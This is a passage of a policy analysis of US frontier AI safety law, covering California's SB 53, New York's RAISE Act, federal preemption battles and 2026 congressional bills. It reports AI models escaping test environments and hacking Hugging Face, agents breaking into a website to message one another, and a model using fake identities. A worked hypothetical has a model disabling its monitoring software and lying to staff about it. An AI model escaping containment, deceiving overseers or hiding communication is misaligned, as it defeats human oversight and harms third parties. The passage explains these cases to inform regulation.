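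The developer must report an incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If it finds an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents.

The injury requirement leaves a large gap. If a foreign spy stole the weights of the world's most capable model, the developer would not have to report the theft under this law until somebody was hurt.

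The whistleblower rules cover employees who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. These employees may report a specific and substantial danger, or a breach of the law, to the attorney general, federal authorities or a responsible person in the company. A large developer must give them an anonymous internal reporting channel and monthly updates on its investigation. If an employee shows in court that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

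Only the attorney general can seek the civil penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation. The penalties apply only to large developers, so a smaller developer that hides an incident breaks the law but cannot be fined under the act.

SB 53 also revives the plan for CalCompute on the same limited terms as SB 1047, although the Economic Security Project (2025) described the law as creating CalCompute in its signing announcement.

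### How the coalition and the companies moved

Two of SB 1047's sponsors, Encode and Economic Security California Action, also sponsored SB 53. The Secure AI Project replaced the CAIS Action Fund as the third sponsor. More than 50 organizations registered support, including the state's labor federation, Common Sense Media, several parents' groups and the University of California. The list is slightly inflated because it counts Encode under three names and includes the Center for AI Policy, which closed that year.

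Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on September 8, three days after the amendments, and was the first large AI company to do so, according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*. It had been lukewarm about SB 1047, and in its letter supporting SB 53 it favored disclosure rules over the earlier bill's "prescriptive technical mandates."

OpenAI had opposed SB 1047. In an August 2025 letter to Newsom, quoted by PYMNTS, it proposed that California presume a developer compliant with state rules if the developer had signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The final law contains a much narrower provision, which allows the Office of Emergency Services to accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of the state's if the federal rule is at least as strict.

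After Newsom signed the bill, OpenAI welcomed this "path toward harmonization" and Meta, another opponent of SB 1047, called the law a positive step. Lima-Strong (2025) points out in *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53* that neither company had openly championed it. Trade groups that count some of the developers as members had asked for a veto, so a company can speak well of a bill in public while its membership dues fund the opposition. Andreessen Horowitz remained critical. Its head of government affairs, Collin McCune, said the law had some thoughtful provisions for start-ups but objected that it regulated how companies develop AI.

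OpenAI's position changed again in 2026, after its models escaped their test environments and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, OpenAI asked California for more regulation, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. On September 9 it endorsed four bills awaiting Newsom's decision, according to Nair. They included SB 813, on independent risk assessments, and AB 1405, on standards for AI auditors. A year earlier, legislators had cut audits from SB 53 to reduce industry opposition.

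### New York's RAISE Act

Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores wrote the RAISE Act, and the Secure AI Project was among the groups that worked for it. New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, three months before SB 53 reached Newsom.

Like SB 1047, the June version covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million in computing power to train, and it barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The maximum penalty was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Developers had to report safety incidents within 72 hours, and the bill defined these incidents more broadly than California did. As Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* explains, unauthorized access to a model's weights could count if it suggested that the model might cause critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt.

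In New York, a governor can sign a bill on the understanding that the legislature will amend it the following year. Both sides therefore had a reason to bargain after the vote, since Governor Hochul could approve the RAISE Act without accepting all of its text, and its sponsors could avoid a veto like the one that ended SB 1047. Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* describes how pressure from the technology industry conflicted with the sponsors' wish for stronger guardrails. California's new law helped the industry, which could now ask for the same rules in both states instead of no rules.

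Hochul signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, soon after President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws. The legislature passed the agreed changes in March 2026 and Hochul signed them on March 27, so the December text is out of date. The final version takes effect on January 1, 2027.

The changes replaced much of the bill with California's wording. They removed the ban on dangerous releases, cut the maximum penalties by 90%, and replaced the computing-cost test for large developers with a $500 million revenue threshold. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final law also omits the third-party audit requirement and whistleblower protections in earlier drafts.

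The final RAISE Act keeps the 72-hour deadline and creates an office in New York's Department of Financial Services to administer the law, funded by fees from large developers. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by Pozza, Scott and White, adds that the office can write rules, so New York may be able to strengthen its requirements without another vote in the legislature. California has no comparable body. A future governor could also leave the New York office understaffed.

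| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (signed in 2025) | RAISE Act (as amended in 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing power | More than 10^26 operations, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue | As in SB 53, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York |
| Main duty | Take reasonable care, and do not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
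| Audit | Every year from 2026 | None | None |
| Liability | Damages and court orders as well as penalties | Civil penalties, no new liability for harm | Civil penalties |
| Reporting deadline | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation | $1 million, $3 million for later violations |

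### One incident under each law

Suppose a developer with $2 billion in revenue discovers at 9 a.m. on Monday, March 1, 2027, that its newest model has switched off its monitoring software and told staff that the software was still running. The model did this during ordinary internal work, not in a test designed to provoke it. Nobody is hurt, but the safety team concludes that the deception has materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

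The company must report to the new office in New York by 9 a.m. on Thursday, March 4, and to California's Office of Emergency Services by Tuesday, March 16. The California report must include the incident's date, the reason it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. The company can amend the report as it learns more.

California exempts these reports from its public records law. The public might first learn of the incident from the state's annual summary, probably in early 2028, and the summary would not name the company.

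If the model were instead attacking a hospital's computers and putting patients' lives at imminent risk, the company would have to alert the police or another suitable authority by 9 a.m. on Tuesday, March 2. It would still have to send the Office of Emergency Services a report by March 16. SB 1047 would have required a report to California's attorney general by March 4 in either case.

If the company decides that the deception did not materially increase catastrophic risk, it does not have to report it in California. A safety employee who disagrees can go to the attorney general, so the whistleblower rules are an important check on the reporting rules. A contractor who found the same problem would not have SB 53's whistleblower protection.

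OpenAI's Hugging Face incident shows how narrow the California definition may be. A model that breaks out of a test and hacks another company has escaped control in the everyday sense, but the law's loss-of-control category would not apply if nobody died or was injured. OpenAI's duty to report would then probably depend on whether the models had also deceived the company about its own controls.

### What the laws have produced so far

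SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026. Its visible results are the safety frameworks that companies publish and the transparency reports they release with new models. The state's first summaries of incidents and whistleblower reports are not due until January 1, 2027 or later. Until they appear, outsiders cannot tell whether developers have had few reportable incidents or have reported only a few of them. Bommasani and colleagues warned about underreporting because even compulsory reporting systems in medicine often miss many cases.

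The California Department of Technology's first recommendations for updating the law's definitions are also due by January 1, 2027. The department can propose a new compute threshold or a different measure, but only the legislature can adopt it.

Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Illinois has since gone further with SB 315, which includes the audits that California's legislators removed and that New York's final law also lacks. The Republican bills in Nebraska, Utah and Tennessee are closer to California's approach because they center on public safety plans. These similarities make it easier for a developer to comply in several states, but they also let opponents in each new state cite a weaker law as the standard.

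### Is disclosure a real gain?

Critics who argue that SB 53 changes little can cite its supporters. Anthropic wrote that the bill would "formalize practices" that it and many other frontier developers already followed, and Senator Scott Wiener's office described it as codifying voluntary commitments. The $1 million penalty is also small, equal to 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue and far less for the largest developers. Because the law lets each company choose its own safeguards, it is open to the charge of "transparency washing," a term some scholars use for disclosure that replaces real change.

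Supporters answer, as Wiener had in 2024, that voluntary promises can lapse. Anthropic argued that without the law, companies with increasingly powerful models would have more reason to cut back their safety and disclosure programs. Under SB 53, a large developer breaks the law if it ignores its own framework or makes a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith. The law also requires companies to give the state information they previously did not have to provide, including assessments of models that the public has never seen. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes this as building the evidence for later regulation.

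Supporters make a convincing case for the narrow claim that SB 53 adds something, because it makes companies' promises legally binding and gives some employees a protected way to report when a company breaks them. It does much less to ensure that those promises are adequate. It may even encourage vague ones, because a company that promises less has fewer ways to violate the law. A developer that weakens its framework must disclose the change, but California cannot make the developer reverse it.

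## Defending state laws against federal preemption

Federal preemption could override California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried twice to block state AI laws. President Trump then pressured the states through an executive order. In June 2026 two representatives proposed suspending some state powers for three years in exchange for federal audits of the largest developers.

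### Forms of preemption

The table shows how each form of preemption would affect the RAISE Act's 72-hour incident-reporting deadline if a federal law set a 15-day deadline like California's.

| Form | Effect on New York's 72-hour duty |
|---|---|
| Moratorium | New York cannot enforce it, and no federal duty takes its place |
| Ceiling | The 15-day federal deadline replaces it, and New York cannot ask for anything faster |
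| Floor | It survives because it is stricter, while a state with a 30-day deadline has to accept 15 days |
| Time limit on a moratorium or ceiling | New York can enforce it again after, say, three years, unless Congress extends the limit |
| Litigation | It stays in force unless a court blocks it, but New York has to defend it |
| Federal funds | New York can keep it, but loses a grant |

If federal law sets a minimum standard that states can exceed, someone has to judge which law is stricter. For example, a state might require reports within 72 hours but only for incidents that injure someone, while the federal law allows 15 days but also covers near misses. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists who would decide such cases as an open question.

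### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2024, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, proposed a "learning period" without state AI rules, according to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*. A year later, the House Energy and Commerce Committee included a moratorium as Section 43201(c) of its part of the budget bill. The moratorium would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws that regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. The House passed the bill that month by a single vote.

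Using the budget bill helped supporters because the Senate can pass one with a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes. However, the Senate's Byrd Rule bars provisions that are mainly about other policy from such bills, so Senator Ted Cruz, who chaired the Commerce Committee, turned the ban into a condition on broadband grants. States that wanted part of a new $500 million fund would have to pause their AI laws. The Senate parliamentarian, who applies the rule, surprised opponents by accepting this condition, but later reopened the question and obtained a revised text.

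Even after the revision, a state that took any of the new money risked losing its whole share of the $42.5 billion broadband program. Obsolete calculated that Montana's share equaled 22 percent of its state budget, while New York's equaled 0.3 percent. The offer would have been hardest to refuse in poorer, rural states, many of them Republican.

Opponents of the ban on enforcing state AI laws included 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now*. The populists Steve Bannon and Mike Davis called the ban a giveaway to technology companies, according to Axios' *What the AI pause collapse signals for tech policy* (2025). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, objected that the ban would stop states from acting when there was no federal plan to replace their laws.

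AI safety groups did a good deal of the organizing:

- ARI and Encode helped arrange a letter from 260 state lawmakers, 130 of them Republicans and 129 Democrats, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation and *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress*.
- ARI, Accountable Tech and Public Citizen gathered more than 25,000 petitions in two weeks (MacKenzie, in *ARI, Accountable Tech, and Public Citizen announce 25,000 petitions opposing AI law*).
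- Encode AI (2025) led a letter from more than 140 organizations, together with Common Sense Media, Fairplay and the Young People's Alliance.
- The Future of Life Institute lobbied against the ban.

Demand Progress, a progressive advocacy group outside the AI safety field, ran the largest public campaign. It reported that its campaigns had led more than 100,000 people to warn Congress about AI policy.

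If every Democrat voted to remove the moratorium, opponents needed only four Republicans. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee was the most outspoken Republican critic. Cruz reached a compromise with her at the end of June that cut the moratorium to five years and exempted laws on child safety and on the use of people's names, voices and likenesses. But it required that state laws place no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal think tank, warned that this wording would cause lawsuits and that the exemptions might not protect the intended laws.

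Advocacy groups argued that Tennessee could lose its protections for children and artists, according to Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025). Blackburn withdrew from the deal and joined Democrat Maria Cantwell in sponsoring an amendment to delete the moratorium. The Senate adopted it 99 to 1 early on July 1, 2025, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting to keep the moratorium.

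The margin exaggerates the opposition, since even Cruz voted to remove the provision once the deal had collapsed. How much the safety groups contributed is also hard to tell. Blackburn's stated reasons were about children, creators and conservatives, not catastrophic risk, and governors had their own reasons to defend state powers. ARI's Brad Carson said the ban failed partly because it was so broad that it threatened many laws voters cared about (MacKenzie, in *Landslide vote of 99 to 1 removes moratorium from budget bill*). If Carson is right, a ban aimed only at frontier safety laws would have been harder to defeat.

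### The defense bill and the executive order

In November 2025, House Republicans considered adding a similar measure to the must-pass annual defense bill. Trump called for "one Federal Standard" on November 18, according to JURIST's *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation* (2025). The next day, Demand Progress brought together more than 250 organizations to ask congressional leaders to keep preemption out of the bill (Demand Progress' *250 Orgs to Congress Don't Ban State AI Laws*). More than 270 state lawmakers and a group of attorneys general also objected. Later attempts to revive the moratorium in must-pass bills failed, according to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*.

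On December 11 Trump signed an executive order, which the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reproduces in full. It gave instructions to several parts of the government:

- The Justice Department had 30 days to form an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws.
- The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws and to make states with such laws ineligible for some of the remaining broadband money.
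- Other agencies had to consider similar conditions on their grants. A state with an offending law could qualify by agreeing not to enforce it while it received the money.
- The Federal Communications Commission had to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard that would override conflicting state laws.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had to explain when the federal ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that make AI models alter truthful outputs.
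- White House advisers had to draft a preemption law for Congress.

A federal reporting standard would be the most direct threat to New York's 72-hour deadline. The order also directed Commerce to look for laws that might force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. Opponents could use that First Amendment argument against SB 53.

The order exempts state laws on child safety, on data centers and computing infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms), and on states' own purchase and use of AI. But these exemptions apply only to the law that the advisers draft, so they do not stop the task force from suing over a child safety law.

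An executive order cannot by itself cancel a state law. To block a state law, the task force must persuade a court that the law is unconstitutional or conflicts with existing federal law.

The attorney general announced the task force on January 9, 2026, in the Justice Department's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026). In April the department joined a lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, arguing that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. This was apparently the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order, according to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026). The department did not immediately answer when Axios asked whether the suit was part of the order's process, according to *Justice Department joins xAI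 challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

In May, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced the law with a weaker one that relies mostly on notifying the people affected. The lawsuit may have contributed to the change, but Colorado had already delayed the law after heavy criticism from industry. In July the FTC proposed a policy statement that used the original law as an example of a state law that federal rules could override, even though Colorado had already repealed it (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*).

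In August the Justice Department filed a statement in xAI's suit against a Minnesota ban on AI tools that "nudify" images of people. The department argued that the ban went further than federal law and that heavy state rules could slow the industry, but it took no position on whether the judge should block the ban (Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*).

Neither case involves a frontier safety law, but the administration has also used informal pressure. Early in 2026 the White House urged Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, to drop an AI transparency bill. Fiefia remained publicly defiant and won election to the state Senate, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). New York's attorney general has since created a unit to enforce the state's AI laws (StateScoop, *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee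 AI safety and enforcement*, 2026).

### The Great American AI Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the moratorium, spent months looking for a Democrat to join him on a preemption bill. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts agreed after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities, in April 2026. On June 4 they released the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft.

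The draft copied much of SB 53's disclosure system and added audits. Large frontier developers would have to hire a federally licensed auditor within a year of enactment and every six months after that. The auditors would judge both whether a company had kept its promises and whether its precautions were adequate. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, would get $100 million a year and the power to write detailed rules. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day.

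In exchange, for three years states could not make or enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of any AI model. They could still apply general laws, such as those on fraud, and regulate how companies offer and use AI after its release. A document from Trahan's office stated that the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

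The draft's effect on incident reporting was mixed. It adopted California's deadlines, including the 24-hour rule for emergencies, which would replace New York's 72-hour deadline. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) notes that the draft would count incidents that had harmed nobody, whereas the state laws require harm for most incidents. A developer could therefore have to report stolen model weights before anyone was hurt. But the draft left out incidents in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring. The company in the earlier example, whose model switched off its monitoring software and lied about it, might no longer have to report this to anyone.

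In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but judged that it would do more harm than good as written, mainly because its preemption clause was too broad. Companies make many changes to a model's behavior during training, so a state rule about a finished chatbot may in practice regulate development. Bullock expected courts to look at a law's effect as well as its wording, as the Supreme Court did in *National Meat Association v. Harris*. The Court struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which only federal law could do.

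On that reading, the draft would almost certainly block parts of a Texas law against AI systems built to produce child sexual abuse material, and possibly many states' chatbot rules for children. The block would last three years, and the draft had no federal child safety rules to replace the state ones.

Several safety groups and many state legislators rejected the draft:

- ARI called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn a floor into a ceiling, and ran advertisements in Trahan's district (Americans for Responsible Innovation's *ARI Launches Massachusetts Ad Campaign Urging Rep. Trahan to Oppose Preemption*).
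- Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the focus on catastrophic risk, but argued that a national standard should protect at least as much as it preempts.
- The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, objected that states would give up child safety and civil rights laws for nothing (Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*).
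- A letter from 203 legislators in 42 states urged Congress to reject the preemption clause (Office of State Senator Michael Moore's *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy* (2026)).

Industry and labor groups also opposed the draft. Obernolte and Trahan narrowed the preemption clause in their later FRONTIER Act, and in November Trahan proposed changing it to set a federal minimum that states could exceed.

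### One national rule or many

Supporters of a single national rule usually complain about conflicting state laws. Obsolete asked them for examples of AI laws with incompatible requirements. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a libertarian group, cited 57 different definitions of AI, but no requirements that a company could not meet at the same time. A developer that reports every incident within 72 hours, for example, also meets a 15-day deadline. The differences still cost companies money, and the strictest state can end up setting the rule for the whole country. A federal floor, which would let states set stricter rules, would not solve either problem.

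Bullock makes a stronger argument for federal law, based on enforcement. Illinois lets developers choose and pay their auditors, sets vague standards for them and gives no agency explicit power to write better ones, so auditors may compete to be lenient. California cannot make xAI improve a safety framework that only cursorily meets the law's requirements. The federal government has more expertise and money, and is the only government that can handle a national security emergency.

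But federal agencies can build that expertise while the states keep their laws. The agencies may also fail to use their powers. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department would oversee much of the draft's system, has generally signaled skepticism about AI safety concerns.

Defenders of state authority point out that states act faster. California, New York and Illinois passed frontier AI laws while Congress passed none. In 2024 Wiener noted that Congress still had no national privacy law six years after California passed its own. Americans for Prosperity (2026), a conservative advocacy group, argues that a temporary freeze would give Congress time to write a balanced framework. But a freeze would already give the industry what it most wants from Congress, so the industry would have less reason to support that framework.

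The best reply to defenders of state authority is that state laws cannot control how the federal government acts when there is no federal statute. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public. Bullock expects more such improvised decisions until Congress acts. Many state officials also want a federal law. In September a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general asked Congress for a comprehensive framework, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI*, 2026).

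### When to accept preemption

Accepting preemption is probably the most valuable concession safety groups can offer the industry. A federal floor gives developers new duties and leaves them exposed to stricter state laws, so they have little reason to support one. A group that rejects every federal ceiling on state laws may have to wait a long time for a federal law.

Bullock would accept "one-to-one" preemption, in which Congress replaces state rules on audits, disclosure and incident reporting with strong federal rules on the same subjects and leaves other state laws alone. By that test, New York could reasonably give up its 72-hour deadline for a 15-day one if developers also faced regular audits by licensed auditors. An audit may find a weakness before it causes an incident, and the 24-hour rule would still cover emergencies. The trade would be bad if New York also had to give up laws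 on subjects the federal bill does not cover.

State duties should end only when the federal ones begin, or developers could go months without either. Limiting preemption to three years helps, but it would still have blocked new state laws on AI development from 2027 through 2029, when models may be far more dangerous, and Congress could extend the limit. State attorneys general should be able to enforce the federal rules in case a federal agency will not.

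Advocates also have to compare a preemption offer with what they might get by waiting. In June 2026 Trahan was offering a broad federal ceiling. By late November Democrats had won the House and Trahan wanted a federal floor, so safety groups had little reason to accept the June terms.

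## Drafting and lobbying for federal legislation

By early December 2026, members of Congress had published three plans to regulate frontier AI that would leave stronger state laws in place. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block a dangerous model. In 2024 the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) offered Congress a bill that would have granted comparable powers, but no member introduced it.

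### How a group gets its text into a bill

Some groups write model legislation, a complete draft that a member of Congress can adopt. The member's office normally sends the draft to the chamber's legislative counsel, nonpartisan lawyers who put it into legal form. To write a full draft, a group has to decide exactly whom the law would cover and what it would punish, but opponents can then attack the specific wording.

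CAIP published its model bill, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, in April 2024. The bill proposed licensing before any well-known accident had given legislators a political reason to accept it, and CAIP closed the next year without finding a sponsor for the bill. Licensing, outside auditors and emergency powers reappear in the bills of late 2026. Their sponsors may have taken little from CAIP, since the incidents of the past summer would have led them to the same ideas.

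Companies write model bills too. In October 2026 Politico published a leaked draft that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Safety groups could object to the draft only because it had leaked. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged that the draft arguably made it legally harder to keep a dangerous model off the market. Four days after the leak, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company would revise the bill.

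Most lobbying concerns bills that a member of Congress has already drafted. Committee staff are usually the most useful people to meet, because they plan hearings and prepare for the markup, the session at which a committee votes on amendments. A group can send them technical comments, which propose new wording and explain the reason for it. A good comment may be very short. For example, to keep the largest gap in California's SB 53 out of a federal bill, a group could ask Congress to strike any words that make the theft of a model reportable only after somebody is hurt.

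Sponsors often publish an outline or discussion draft to attract such comments. When Representative Don Beyer and two colleagues outlined one of the three plans in November, he said they were still seeking input from "experts and safety leaders", according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). A committee may also invite a group to testify, which puts its argument on the public record. Staff generally choose witnesses they already know, so the private meetings come first.

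Groups also look for sponsors in both parties. They found seven Republicans and four Democrats to sponsor the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act in July 2026. According to the Office of Sen. Adam Schiff (2026), the bill follows a law that has let companies and the government share information about cyber threats for a decade. The Alliance for Secure AI and the Center for AI Safety endorsed it, and so did the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump. Republicans are much easier to recruit for a bill that extends a familiar law than for one that creates a regulator.

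Even a popular bill may never get a vote. *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026) reports that members had introduced dozens of AI bills in the two chambers by September 2026. Supporters therefore try to attach their text to a bill that Congress has to pass, such as the annual defense bill, which advocates of chip controls have also used. Party leaders and committee chairs settle much of that bill in private, so a small group needs one of them on its side. In November 2025, the industry's allies considered the same method for their ban on state AI laws.

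### What changed in 2025 and 2026

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The bill would require the Energy Department to test advanced AI systems and would bar companies from deploying such systems unless they took part in the testing. Violators would be fined at least $1 million a day. Safety groups now had a bipartisan bill that did more than require disclosure, but they still lacked the support of the Senate's leaders.

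The subject became more urgent the next summer, when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face and a report by the UK's AI Security Institute described an Anthropic model that had taken on several fake identities. On September 4, while the Senate was still in recess, Reuters reported that OpenAI agents had broken into a German website in May and used it as a message board for one another. According to Irwin (2026), in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*, OpenAI officials had known about the break-in for weeks and had not disclosed it.

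In response to the Hugging Face attack, Representative Suhas Subramanyam sought to add language on containing models to a House bill, the FRONTIER Act, and pressed for a September markup (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Another House bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would have a federal agency track how well AI systems do AI research on their own. It was a response to a July statement by more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, they had asked the government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development.

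In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, publicly resigned, warning that AI threatened human existence. The announcement went viral and drew an online backlash. According to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then published an essay urging the industry to slow down, and OpenAI pledged to do so and paused training of its most capable models. The resignation probably added to the pressure on Congress, but its effect is hard to isolate because so much else happened within a few weeks.

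Senators were also negotiating a safety bill. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 10 that members of both parties might introduce it the following week. The negotiators wanted to give AI companies a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions, and to let the federal government block unsafe models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the draft would also override state AI laws. Meanwhile, Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

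### The coalition letter of September 16

Two days after the report about overriding state laws, 20 organizations sent their joint letter to the Senate's Republican and Democratic leaders, John Thune and Chuck Schumer. About 12 of the 20 work mainly on causes other than AI safety, such as consumer protection, clean elections and family life. The individual signatories included Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher.

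In the letter, which Americans for Responsible Innovation published, the organizations asked for binding standards set by the government, mandatory independent evaluation, and a federal minimum that states could exceed. They wanted evaluation both before a company uses a model internally and before it releases the model.

The signatories acknowledged that AI companies had recently made voluntary promises of transparency, but argued that the companies themselves decide how far such promises go. The signatories did not specify which agency should act or what would have to be proven about a model, leaving Congress to draft the hardest provisions.

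Lau and colleagues report that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month. In *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, Hashim and Irwin (2026) write that a deal on the bill Thune was reportedly preparing with Democrat Amy Klobuchar still seemed far off in early October. They add that some Democrats feared Republicans would rush through a bill of their own between the election and January.

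### Three bills compared

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it on July 23 with four cosponsors, for a total of three members from each party (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The bill came seven weeks after the discussion draft, which was unusually fast for Congress, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. Policy Gradients, a newsletter of the Foundation for American Innovation, explains that the July text would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, but generally not state rules on how people use AI.

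On November 19, Trahan outlined a revised version that instead set the federal floor safety groups had asked for. According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), it also listed recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system trains a more powerful successor without human help, as a new kind of catastrophic risk. Obernolte, the bill's Republican co-leader, has not formally joined the new version, though Trahan says they are still talking.

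Democrats Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy of Utah published an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act on the same day as Trahan's, and a discussion draft about two weeks later. Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act in the Senate on December 3, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. The table draws mainly on the comparison in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

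| | FRONTIER (revised) | SAFE AI (draft) | MONITOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors' parties | Democratic | Both | Democratic |
| Regulator | New body in the Commerce Department | New body in the Commerce Department | New body in the Commerce Department |
| Who tests | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organizations |
| Test for release | No binding federal safety standards | Standards set by the government | Government approval |
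| Power to block | The government may block a dangerous model | The commerce secretary may block a release and issue emergency orders | No release without approval |
| Automated AI research | Named as a catastrophic risk | The regulator may limit it | No direct limit |
| Stronger state laws | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force |

An independent verification organization is a private body that the government licenses to check developers. Under the bill Obernolte and Trahan wrote together, these verifiers would monitor a developer's risks continuously and report at least twice a year to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*. SAFE would instead rely on the government's own staff.

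SAFE also goes furthest on automated research. CAISI could require a company to set limits on how fast its models' abilities grow, or on the resources it uses to develop them, such as computing power. It could also require "meaningful human oversight" of the work. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research and development.

The draft adds liability for developers whose models take unintended actions against third parties. If an AI agent broke into another company's computers, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face, the victim could seek compensation from the developer. SAFE also includes a civil penalty, which goes to the government rather than the victim.

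SAFE's main weakness is its timetable. The commerce secretary would get the emergency powers almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider a very long wait given how fast AI is advancing.

SAFE meets all three demands in the September letter. FRONTIER does not meet the first because it has no binding federal standards. MONITOR comes closer because the government decides whether to approve each model, but its licensing covers only release, and the signatories also wanted models evaluated before internal use.

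### One model release under each bill

Suppose all three bills become law on March 1, 2027, and SAFE's 18-month period ends on September 1, 2028. In October 2028, a company finishes a model trained with 5 × 10^26 operations, five times the threshold in the July FRONTIER text. Its staff plan to start using the model for their own research immediately and start selling it on December 1. Early tests suggest that it can write working attacks on hospital software and do most of the work of designing its successor.

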